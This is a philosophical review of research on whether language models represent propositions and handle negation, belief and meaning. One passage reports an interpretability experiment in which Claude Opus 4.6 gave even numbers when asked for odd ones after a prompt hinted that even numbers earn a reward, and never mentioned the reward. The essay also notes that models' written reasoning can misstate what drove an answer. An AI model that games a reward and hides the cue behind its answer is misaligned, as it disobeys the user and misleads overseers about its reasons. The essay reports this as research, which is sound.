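In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) study outputs that are wrong whatever the facts are. In one example, they told Llama 2 to check whether a hypothesis could be false if a premise was true, and to answer "entailment" if it could not. The premise was that a young girl rides her bike, and the hypothesis was that this little girl is riding her bike. The model wrote that the hypothesis could not be false but then answered "neutral", which is wrong under those instructions whatever the facts about the girl and her bike.

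They call such outputs strong hallucinations. Formally, let μ(p | E) be the model's probability for p given evidence E, and let P_w(p | E) be the objective probability of p given E if the world were in state w. The model strongly hallucinates that p if μ(p | E) differs significantly from P_w(p | E) for every possible w and every objective distribution.

Asher and Bhar blame the way models treat "not". In a transformer, "not" contributes to the activations through the same weighted sums as any other token, whereas in logic it is an operation on the whole content of a sentence. They then offer a proof that models must strongly hallucinate. It assumes that a model chooses its outputs by the probabilities it gives to strings of tokens, and that these add up to 1. If any string other than A and "not A" has some probability, then

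μ(A) + μ(not A) < 1

but the probabilities of a proposition and its negation must add up to exactly 1. The proof also has a part about logical truths. "Not both A and not A" is certain whatever A is, so every sentence of this form should have a probability of 1. There are endlessly many of them, and at most one string can have that probability.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that models are illogical. Suppose someone asks where Ana is, and a model gives a probability of 0.6 to "Ana is in Rome", 0.1 to "Ana is not in Rome" and 0.3 to "I don't know". The first two add up to only 0.7. But these are the probabilities that the model will *produce* each sentence. A perfectly logical person who might give any of the three replies would have probabilities like these too, so by the same proof that person would be strongly hallucinating.

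To avoid this result, Asher and Bhar need a reason to treat the probability of a string as a degree of belief. They assume that the two play the same role, since a person's sincere assertions depend on degrees of belief and a model's outputs depend on the probabilities of strings. But Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street that there is no workable way to get from one to the other. Also, if the only likely replies are "yes" and "no", their probabilities add up to almost 1, so the shortfall is hardly the significant difference that the definition requires.

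The proof also doesn't depend on how "not" enters the activations. It would apply even to a model whose internal handling of negation was perfect, as long as the model produced its output by choosing among strings. Treating "not" like other tokens may still cause logical errors, but that is a hypothesis to test with experiments on negation.

Asher and Bhar's remedy is to make negation an operation on probabilities. They take the model's probability for the positive sentence in a context C and calculate the other from it:

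μ(not A | C) = 1 − μ(A | C)

In Asher and Bhar's example, a model gives a probability of 0.8 to Paris as the capital of France, 0.15 to Toulouse and 0.05 to Marseille. The negations get 0.2 for "not Paris", 0.85 for "not Toulouse" and 0.95 for "not Marseille". These add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of alternative outputs. They make sense as probabilities of propositions, several of which can be true together. Asher and Bhar therefore reinterpret μ as measuring the set of continuations consistent with a sentence, which is close to the possible-worlds account of propositions.

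On one set of inference problems with added negation, this method raised Llama 2's accuracy from 43 to 72 per cent. Rules outside the model supplied the logic of "not", and the researchers had to mark by hand which part of some sentences "not" applied to. But the method worked only because the model's judgements about positive sentences were fairly good. That is some evidence that the model had usable information about what those sentences mean, and against the view that it has only words.

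### Does the proof reach written reasoning?

Asher and Bhar extend their proof to models that write out chains of deductions, and claim that a long enough chain will certainly contain an error. They reason that the probability of a chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If each step has a probability of 0.99, a particular chain of 100 steps has a probability of about 0.37, and longer chains are less probable.

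This is again the probability of a particular string. Suppose there are ten correct ways to write the next line at each step, and the model gives each a probability of 0.1. Any particular chain of 20 steps then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, yet the model never makes a mistake. Errors become inevitable only if each step has some minimum chance of a *logical* mistake and the model leaves its mistakes uncorrected. Some models may meet these conditions, but the proof doesn't show that they do.

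The inequality holds for reasoning models, because they choose among strings too, but it doesn't show how often they contradict themselves. The experiments don't show this either, since they used BERT, RoBERTa and Llama 2, none of which is a reasoning model. Asher and Bhar also limit their negative results to probabilities learned from bodies of text, and reasoning models have had further training. Millière and Buckner cite newer models that increasingly solve advanced competition problems requiring valid step-by-step proofs, so if error is inevitable, it must often come only after a model has completed a substantial proof.

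### Meaning and intention

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that a sentence has a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right sort of intentions, and that language models have no such intentions. If both claims are right, a model's outputs express no propositions, so they are neither true nor false and can't contradict each other.

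In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would still judge that she said something false. Her intention therefore helps determine what she said, even when another interpretation fits the situation better.

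They extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one they are using. The intention need not be conscious. Sita only needs to have a concept of the animal and to be led to speak by a thought containing that concept.

A model may have a state that does the same job as a speaker's intention. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a model uses the same vector for "bat" whether the word refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true of the embedding, but later activations depend on context. In one of their examples, a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats. Its activation at "bat" could differ from the one it would compute in a text about cricket, and the difference could affect what it writes next. On their account, such an activation is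 at least a candidate for an unconscious intention.

They also say that a set of vectors, like a set of marks on paper, has infinitely many possible interpretations. But the same is true of neural activity, so they would need to show that a model lacks whatever picks out the right interpretation for Sita's brain. Their further claim that a system trained to predict tokens could at most intend to predict tokens looks like the redescription fallacy.

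Other critics deny that meaning requires these intentions. Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, such as the history of its use. In an example that Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt from Mandelkern and Linzen, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so her only belief about Peano is false. When she repeats it, she is still talking about Peano because she, like a language model, got the name from people who used it for him.

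Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is no longer using it to talk about the emperor. According to Millière and Buckner, Koch thinks that a model's design can replace this intention, because it makes the model continue existing patterns of use, while Pepp thinks that mechanical repetition is enough. These replies are plausible for a name like "Peano" but less convincing for "bat", because the word's history supplies two meanings and doesn't determine which one is meant. The rest of the conversation could determine it, but in Sita's case the circumstances pointed to the wrong meaning.

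A different reply draws on conceptual-role semantics, the view that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. This view is most plausible for logical words. To mean *and* by "and" is to be disposed to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of them from "A and B". Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant, for the sake of argument, that models conform to these rules. But an electronic circuit can follow the same pattern with high and low voltages, and this doesn't make the voltages mean anything. The pattern amounts to conjunction only if A and B already express propositions.

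This is a good objection to defining "and" in isolation. A defender could say that the whole set of inferences, including the one from "wholly red" to "not wholly green", gives A and B their content at the same time. This reply works for models only if they have real inferential roles, and Millière and Buckner think it is still unclear whether statistical connections between tokens provide them.

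### Sorting sentences without meaning anything

Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right about outputs, the sentences a user asks a model to compare may still have meanings, because people wrote them. The three statements about Ana express propositions whatever is true of the model.

A simple program could take the three statements as logical formulas, fill in the table for Paris and Rome, and turn on a red light if no row makes them all true. The program has no intentions, but the light comes on exactly when the statements conflict. A model's "No, these can't all be true" might work the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain knowledge by treating a model's outputs as if they were meaningful, which they call giving the outputs an "ersatz meaning". If the model's answer is a reliable sign of conflict, a reader who treats it as a warning can learn which sets of statements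 conflict.

They also make the stronger claim that models cannot store information about meaning at all. Even if this were true, a model could still detect strictly logical conflicts from the form of the sentences, as the program with the red light does. The claim relies largely on the arguments about vectors and training, which are the weakest part of the paper.

To judge correctly whether two sentences are compatible, a model needs to respond to what their writers meant. "A bat is stuck in the window" and "No bat is stuck in the window" are compatible if one writer means the animal and the other means the sports equipment. The surrounding text often contains evidence of which they meant, and a model could use that evidence without having any intentions of its own.

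## The argument that internal states of language models carry propositions

Philosophers who think that language models represent propositions usually look for these representations in the models' activations. Their case therefore depends on what it takes for a list of numbers to represent a claim and on whether researchers have found any lists that do, not on whether the text a model produces means anything.

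### Concepts and attitudes

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes between two things that researchers might find inside a model: concepts, such as *kill* or *humans*, and attitudes to propositions. Researchers who found both of those concepts active would still not know whether the model represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans".

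Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system can take different attitudes to the same proposition. A model that represents members of some group as often being denied loans might be treating this as a fact, treating it as a goal, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Supposition matters most for judging compatibility, since a person checking whether three statements about Ana can all be true has to consider them together without believing them.

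Belief and desire are usually taken to be mental states, and it is controversial whether any AI system has a mind. Chalmers avoids this question by using what he calls generalized propositional attitudes, which require neither a mind nor consciousness. In this sense, a thermostat represents that the temperature is 60 degrees and has the goal that it be 70. The contents of these attitudes need not be structured like sentences. For example, a mouse's internal map of its surroundings can be right or wrong, and its content might be a set of possible worlds.

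If a standard for representing propositions is loose enough to include thermostats, it would be surprising if a language model didn't meet it. Such a standard makes the affirmative claim much easier to defend, but also less informative. Nothing in a thermostat represents "60 or 70 degrees", or the fact that two claims conflict. The interesting question is therefore whether a model can represent a wide range of propositions and combine them.

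### Logging a model's thoughts

Chalmers proposes thought logging as a long-term goal, in which one system lists another system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain move will win, and then the goal of making that move. A complete log could be endless, because someone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. He suggests limiting the log to attitudes that are active at the time. A neural network would hold these in its activations and the inactive ones in its weights.

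He concedes that no method he reviews comes close to this:

- Model editing works on one fact at a time, and its results are fragile.
- Training a probe requires researchers to choose a proposition in advance and to know when it is true.
- Sparse autoencoders can turn up things nobody was looking for, but mostly concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Something else has to show how the concepts combine, and experiments on binding are one way to find out.
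- A model's written reasoning is already in sentences, but it often misreports what led to the answer.

There is no complete theory of what gives an internal state its content, so researchers could know every weight and activation in a model and still disagree about which propositions its internal states carry.

Later work has come closer. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, then removed the need for questions with known answers in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). They used one copy of a model to turn an activation into an English description and a second copy to turn the description back into an activation. Training rewarded the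 pair for reconstructing the original activation accurately. The reconstructions captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the activations.

In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in the prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of one activation and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's activation at the same token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. They see this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the situation.

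Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pick out an activation without containing anything true about what the activation does. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both pick out Texas, but only the first explains how a model might get from Dallas to Austin. They add that the state altered by the intervention might have been a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a disposition towards a certain output, since the effect could have been the same in each case.

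This is a good reason not to read the descriptions as a log, especially since Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the input text were common and did not become rarer with training. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the state carried a proposition, because a representation of the instructions would still have the content that even numbers earn a reward. The state would lack such content only if it were a bare disposition to write even numbers, which the experiment does not rule out.

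### What theories of representation require

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether language models meet the conditions set by each of the main philosophical theories of representation. Their central example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues (2023) trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules.

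Informational theories require a state to carry information about what it represents. The philosopher Fred Dretske's strict version requires the state to make the claim it represents certain, given suitable background conditions, while other versions require only that it make the claim more probable. Othello-GPT's activations carry information about the board, since probes could use them to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

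Causal theories also require the state to affect what the system does. Othello-GPT might have stored only the list of moves, with the probe computing the board from that list. To test this, the researchers changed the activations to match a different board, and the model's predicted moves changed to fit that board.

Fodor, who held a theory of this kind, also wanted representations to interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. An experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku that Šekrst and Geld describe is a better example of such interaction. Researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found that a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When they replaced that feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But the feature they replaced stands for a concept, Texas. The claim that Dallas is in Texas has to lie in whatever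 leads the model from Dallas to Texas, which may be its weights.

Structural theories require relations among a system's states to mirror relations among the things they represent, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Researchers found places arranged in Llama 2's activations much as they are on a world map. Structure alone doesn't determine what a map represents, since different things can be arranged in the same way. But once something else determines that, an activation that puts Paris in a certain position can represent Paris's location correctly or incorrectly.

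Teleosemantic theories say that a state represents whatever it was selected to track, which lets them count the frog's response to a bee as an error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training can do for a language model what evolution did for the frog, because it keeps the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while adjustments in training are not. They are probably right, though it can still be unclear which function training selected. A state in Othello-GPT might have the function of tracking the piece on a square, or only which moves can come next.

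The case for Othello-GPT is strong because one small model meets several conditions, and "there is a black piece on e4" is clearly a proposition. However, Othello-GPT learned a game with 64 squares and no words for "not" or "or". It shows that next-token training can produce states with truth conditions, but not how far this extends to models trained on ordinary text. Goldstein and Levinstein also report less favourable evidence that Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of narrow rules, and that models that learn "A is B" often fail on "B is A". They suggest that in such cases the representations exist but are extremely complex and depend heavily on context.

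### Beliefs without settled desires

Goldstein and Levinstein are much more cautious about desires and intentions. According to interpretationists, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, and it can't have one without the other. Stalnaker, for instance, held that believing something is partly a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Coding agents seem to fit this description when they break a task into parts, follow a plan and revise it after a test fails. But the user sets their goals, they usually start each session afresh, and post-training may have given them tendencies that don't form a unified set of aims.

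The problem Goldstein and Levinstein take most seriously is instability, meaning that a small change in a prompt's wording can change what a model does. They leave open whether each conversation involves a different agent with its own beliefs and desires, or whether a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the variation. They also leave open whether a model must internally tag something as true to believe it.

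More capable models seem more stable in at least one respect. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a hidden degree of belief about each case from many of a model's responses. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90 per cent of the inferred belief's power to predict the other responses. Weaker models' stated probabilities were poorer summaries, and their inferred beliefs fitted their actions less well. However, this "belief" is a quantity in a statistical model of the responses, and inferring it did not require finding it in the language model's activations.

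None of this has to be settled before asking whether a model can judge compatibility, which doesn't require wanting anything.

### Four criteria for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe what researchers would have to find inside a model to be justified in calling it a belief. They are looking for a way in which the model marks claims as true or false, or as more or less probable, and uses the marks in working out what to write. The simplest version would be a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. They set four criteria, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree. These are simple illustrations, several adapted from theirs:

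| Criterion | A state that passes | A state that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: it is mostly right about settled facts | It marks "Paris is in France" and most other familiar truths as true | It marks familiar truths as true no more often than familiar falsehoods |
| Coherence: it respects logic and meaning | It gives "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
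| Uniformity: it works the same way across subjects | One direction separates truths from falsehoods about both cities and plants | The direction that indicates truth for cities indicates falsehood for plants |
| Use: the model relies on it | After researchers push "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", the model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain | The same push changes none of the model's answers |

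Accuracy can't be the only criterion, because other properties correlate with truth in any practical test. A probe might have learned to detect statements that are easy to verify online, and some probes that did well on simple statements failed once researchers added "not" to them.

Uniformity matters partly because it would let researchers read off a model's beliefs on subjects where they don't know the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein grant that a model might track the truth in a more piecemeal way and still have beliefs in some sense.

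Use is the hardest to test, because what a system does with a belief depends on its aims. Someone who wants to inform you and someone who wants to deceive you both benefit from true beliefs, but they will say different things.

### Why coherence is among the criteria

Herrmann and Levinstein want a state's readings to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. They also want the readings to be "rich", meaning that a method that works for two sentences should also work for the sentence that joins them with "and".

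Part of their reason comes from philosophical theories of belief. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both thought that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs unless those beliefs largely fit together. Another reason is about measurement. If rewording a sentence without changing its meaning changes the reading, the probe is probably responding to the wording rather than the meaning. And if a model's readings for "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than seven" were very different, there would be no good answer to what the model believed.

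Handling logical relations is therefore partly a test of whether a model represents propositions at all. Mácha argued that models lack propositions and so can't judge compatibility. If coherence is a criterion, a failure to handle logical relations can also be evidence that a model lacks propositions. For example, if a state's readings were unaffected by "not" and "or", however researchers decoded them, there would be reason to doubt that the state represented what the sentences say.

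The test extends to larger sets of statements. If n statements cannot all be true, at most n − 1 of them are true in any possible situation, so their probabilities must satisfy

P(A₁) + P(A₂) + … + P(Aₙ) ≤ n − 1

The probabilities of "Ana is in Paris or Rome", "Ana is not in Paris" and "Ana is not in Rome" can't add up to more than 2. If a probe read 0.9 for each, the total would be 2.7, so the three readings would be incoherent, even though any two of them would be coherent together.

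Failing this test once would not prove much, since people's beliefs are inconsistent too. The model could also pass without being able to judge compatibility. Its readings might stay within the limit because it has good information about Ana, even if it has no internal state that registers the conflict and affects its answer to "Can these all be true?"

Coherence alone also doesn't establish belief. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that a state that tracked what is true in some other possible world would be perfectly coherent. It would lack the accuracy that belief requires, so it wouldn't be a belief about the actual world. But it would still carry propositions, much as a reader can keep track of what is true in a novel. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four criteria to a model's representations of emotion and finds nothing for accuracy to measure.

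### Does training reward truth?

A common objection is that next-token training rewards plausible text whether or not it is true, so there is no reason for a model to develop states that track truth. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote in 2022 that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he says he did not mean this as a reductionist claim, but he still thinks it is misleading to speak of a completely passive system's beliefs.

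The objection that language models only predict the next word is close to the redescription fallacy because, as Herrmann and Levinstein argue, it confuses a system's goal with its means of achieving it. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, and we track the truth about many things because doing so helped our ancestors reproduce. Similarly, a model that has to predict the next word of a physics textbook might do better if it represents some physics.

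That shows only that truth-tracking states are possible. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way in which they could arise. They trained small transformers on artificial texts containing two statements, each made up of a subject and an attribute, such as "capital of France" and "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes were correct. Otherwise both were picked at random from n possibilities. A model that has memorised the facts, but ignores whether the first statement was correct, can do no better than to give the correct second attribute a probability of

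ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

If ρ is 0.8 and n is 20, this is 0.81. A model that checks the first statement can do better, giving the correct attribute a probability close to 1 after a true statement and only 0.05 after a false one. The transformers learned to do this by first memorising the facts and then, more slowly, developing a direction that separated true statements from false ones. In a simplified version analysed mathematically, the model compares the attribute it predicts with the one in the text, and the two partly cancel out when they match.

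Outside the laboratory, this requires false statements to occur near other false statements. Ravfogel and colleagues found that two events in the same news article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels usually record whether the text presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a bridge did not collapse would count as "false". The hypothesis is still plausible, because some writers are more reliable than others.

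"True" in these experiments also just means "frequent in the training text". If most writers repeated the myth that people use ten per cent of their brains, the same process would lead a model to mark it as true. Next-token training can therefore favour states that track what texts agree on. Texts often agree on the truth, but not always, so such a state would sometimes be mistaken, as beliefs are.

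Post-training can add more direct pressure towards truth. Chalmers notes that it typically rewards true answers, though imperfectly. Human raters can only go by what seems true to them, and they may also reward what they want to hear. The pressure should be strongest where the answer can be checked, as in arithmetic.

Accurate prediction may not make a model's probabilities coherent. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) measures a model's understanding by whether someone could make a guaranteed profit by betting against its probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.7 to "Ana is in Rome" in one conversation and 0.5 to "Ana is not in Rome" in another. At those prices, it would pay 1.20 for two bets, exactly one of which pays out 1, and would lose 0.20 wherever Ana is. Next-token training scores each prediction in its own context, so it never directly penalises the mismatch. The paper argues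 that no amount of data or scale can remove this defect, and that training has to compare answers across contexts. If so, next-token training could select for states that track truth fairly well but are not fully coherent.

### What would count against the affirmative case

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that a failure is evidence that a system lacks a capacity only if there is no equally good explanation on which the system has it. For example, models have miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry" because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. People also make odd mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although they know that it was Noah's Ark.

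Defenders of the argument could explain away almost any negative result with Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that a representation may be present but very complex. Herrmann and Levinstein do think it would not be very useful to say that models have beliefs if no internal state meets their criteria. But they expect better methods to find uniformity where current ones don't, so how much a failed search shows depends on the methods used.

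Stronger evidence against the argument would show what a model relies on instead of propositions. Suppose a model correctly judges whether statements about people and cities conflict, but researchers trace its answers to a superficial cue, such as how many words the statements share. If the model's success disappeared whenever they removed the cue, and the states that probes had identified as "true" or "false" also tracked the cue, there would be little reason to say those states represented propositions. The case for propositions would be weaker still if the same thing happened across many subjects and in the most capable models.

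## The argument that content is fixed by behaviour and inference

People usually attribute beliefs to one another correctly by going on what others say and do, even though nobody has found a proposition by looking inside a person's head. A third group of philosophers thinks this practice shows what it is to have a belief. On their view, a system's states get their content from how the whole system speaks, acts and reasons. Searching a network for an item that corresponds to a proposition would therefore be the wrong test, and failing to find one would prove little.

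### Radical interpretation

In 1973 Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. The interpreter has to work out what the speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes, and needs each answer to get the other. Suppose the speaker says "tolm" whenever it rains. If the speaker can tell when it is raining, "tolm" probably means that it is raining. But if the interpreter has no idea what the speaker believes about the weather, "tolm" could mean anything.

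Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, on which the interpreter assigns meanings and beliefs that make the speaker largely right and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. In a passage that *Language Without Propositions* quotes, he divides this into two principles. Under the principle of correspondence, the interpreter takes the speaker to be responding to the same features of the world as the interpreter would. Under the principle of coherence, the interpreter credits the speaker with "a modicum of logic". He thought these were more than rules of thumb, because if no interpretation makes a creature largely right and consistent, we have no reason to say that it has beliefs or says anything.

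In David Lewis's 1974 version of the problem, the interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings from those facts, whereas Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Chalmers suggests a version for AI systems that starts from the computational facts, including the weights, activations and training history, and relevant facts about the environment. Lewis's approach therefore allows activations as evidence, but it doesn't require each belief to have its own activation, because the interpreter is looking for the best account of the whole system.

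### The dispute over charity

Mácha argues that language models fail Davidson's test. He says their false statements are so pervasive that an interpreter cannot find the "background of massive agreement" against which particular errors would make sense. If so, radical interpretation gives us no grounds for attributing beliefs to models.

Chalmers had already answered a more general complaint about unreliability by pointing out that people give many wrong answers too. He thinks a model that is consistently right about something probably has a true belief about it, and one that consistently gives the same wrong answer probably has a false belief. When the model's answer depends on the prompt, it may have no stable belief. He compares these cases to the human states that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "in-between believing".

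Mácha replies that a person's mistakes occur within a system of beliefs that can justify claims, whereas a model produces truths and falsehoods by the same statistical mechanism. This changes the test, because Davidson's interpreter doesn't ask what mechanism produces the speaker's sentences. Human brains presumably don't have separate machinery for mistakes either. If a system also needs a particular internal architecture to have beliefs, Mácha's argument depends on that requirement rather than on charity.

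Mácha doesn't say how much falsehood would be too much, and no single error rate could settle it, because the rate depends on the questions. A model will do worse on the birthdays of minor politicians than on whether dogs have legs, and an interpreter also has to count the many beliefs of the second sort. Millière and Buckner report that leading models match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science, though they warn that such scores can be inflated when test questions appear in the training text. Even so, Mácha's phrase "massive falsity" seems a poor description of what current models write.

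The pattern of a model's errors is better evidence of its beliefs than the error rate is. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions and get 200 wrong. Model A gives the same answer to a question however it is worded. Model B answers 600 of the questions correctly however they are worded and guesses at the other 400. If a researcher rewords every question, model A will repeat all its answers, while model B will change about 200 of them. The natural interpretation is that model A has 800 true beliefs and 200 false ones, and that model B has 600 true beliefs and no settled view about the rest.

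Even being wrong about everything would not disqualify a model if its errors were stable. If a speaker calls every red thing "green" and every green thing "red", a charitable interpreter concludes that the speaker has swapped the two words. Mácha would have support if a model's answers changed with the wording, even on the plainest matters, in a way that no interpretation could make sense of. Contradictions would count too, though charity requires only that a speaker be largely consistent.

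### Belief, acceptance and behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes and similar tools cannot identify beliefs unless researchers also study what a model does in many different settings. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it, which they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. An engineer who believes that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes may still accept, for planning purposes, that it can carry only 30.

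Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same whatever is at stake, while acceptance varies with the practical situation. The engineer would say 40 if nothing depended on her answer. To find out whether a model believes or merely accepts a claim, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the stakes separately and see how the model responds. A probe built from sentences marked "true" and "false" can't distinguish belief from acceptance, because either kind of state could affect the model's output and fit with its other states.

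Friedman and Duede borrow a neuroscience example from Krakauer and colleagues (2017) about fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. Researchers had studied the fish by applying signals across the whole body. They later observed how the fish caught prey, and learned from this that prey produce narrower signals and that the broad ones come mainly from other fish communicating. When they applied narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed.

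The equivalent for a language model is to vary its prompt, its tools and the conversation so far. Friedman and Duede describe a study in which Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on questions such as whether to ban single-use plastics, then gave them a related choice, such as between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, their stated views shifted significantly and their choices shifted accordingly. Friedman and Duede point out that this finding is useful whether or not the models really believe anything.

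Friedman and Duede are right that a probe tested on a fixed list of sentences can't separate belief from acceptance. But researchers could read the same probe while varying the evidence and the stakes, so the argument favours combining the two methods, which Friedman and Duede largely accept. The argument also concerns belief rather than propositions, since the engineer can work out what conflicts with the 30-tonne limit even if she merely accepts it.

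Relying on behaviour alone also creates a problem. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Davidson's interpreter would have to credit it with beliefs, which seems wrong, whereas Lewis's interpreter could open it up and find the table. Millière and Buckner note that language models are not literally Blockheads, because they produce text absent from their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. Behavioural tests still have to rule out the possibility that a model succeeds by using superficial patterns.

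### One number behind sixteen answers

The most direct behavioural test so far is in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, published in September 2026 by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder. They start from the interpretationist view of belief and test whether a single number for each case, representing the model's degree of belief, can predict the model's answers to many different questions about that case.

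They used 500 cases from each of three areas:

- **Kidney disease:** does this patient, described by age, weight, medical history and so on, have chronic kidney disease?
- **Werewolf:** in this transcript of a game in which some players have secret roles, is a particular player a werewolf?
- **Forecasts of experiments:** which of two conditions in a social science survey experiment produced the higher average result?

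Each model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Most of the decisions came in matched sets that should have the same answer. For example, one prompt told the model to screen a patient if the probability of disease, p, was at least 20 per cent. Another offered a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point otherwise. That bet is worth taking on average when

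4p − (1 − p) > 0

which means when p is greater than 1/5. A third prompt said that missing a case was four times as costly as screening a healthy patient, which gives the same threshold.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has a hidden number z between 0 and 1, and that the probability P of answering "yes" to a particular decision question follows

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α + β ln(z / (1 − z)), with β > 0

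The values of α and β depend on the question, but z depends only on the case. Because β is positive, a higher z always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, any pattern of answers would pass the test, since a single number can encode any pattern if the decoding rule is complicated enough.

They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they estimated z from the three likelihood questions and used it to predict the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse. The nine models were three sizes of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra. For the highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80 to 95 per cent of the time, against 50 by chance, and accounted for about 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. The weaker models were much less predictable. Using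 two hidden numbers per case instead of one made almost no difference.

For the best models, a formula fitted to two of the areas also predicted decisions in the third, even when those decisions came in a form the formula had not covered. The weaker models were also more affected by how a decision was presented. They often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra.

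The hidden number also depends on the reasoning that precedes it. In a further experiment, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each wrote five pieces of reasoning about the same case, and the researchers collected five probability estimates after each piece. About half of the variation in a model's estimates for a case was due to which piece of reasoning came before them. If these models have beliefs, they partly form them within a conversation, so two conversations about the same patient can end in different beliefs.

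This is good evidence that an interpretationist can attribute degrees of belief to capable models, at least on questions like these. It is less clear how much this attribution tells us about the models. A simple program that calculates a patient's risk and compares it with a threshold would pass the kidney test perfectly. It couldn't play Werewolf, so the models' success across different areas is still significant. But the prompts told the models to give their reasoning first, and a capable model could have written down an estimate and applied the stated rule to it. An interpretationist would accept this, because they care about the pattern and not about where the number is stored.

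The bigger limitation is that each case concerns a single yes-or-no matter. None of the 16 questions is about whether several claims can be true together, so a model could do well on all of them and still handle "not" and "or" badly.

### Content as inferential role

Robert Brandom's inferentialism, set out in *Making It Explicit* (1994), is a form of conceptual-role semantics centred on the relations between claims. Someone could train a parrot to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and it might be as reliable as a person. Brandom thinks the parrot still lacks the concept of red, because it doesn't treat "That's red" as a reason for "That's coloured" or as ruling out "That's green". On his view, to grasp a content is to be able to tell what follows from it, what supports it and what it excludes.

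Brandom explains entailment in terms of incompatibility, saying that one claim entails another if everything incompatible with the second is also incompatible with the first. "The ball is wholly red" entails "The ball is coloured" because whatever rules out its being coloured, such as its being perfectly transparent, also rules out its being wholly red. *Taking nonlogical concepts seriously*, an introduction to later work by Ulf Hlobil and Brandom (2024), similarly treats premises as a good reason for a conclusion if it is incoherent to accept them all and reject the conclusion.

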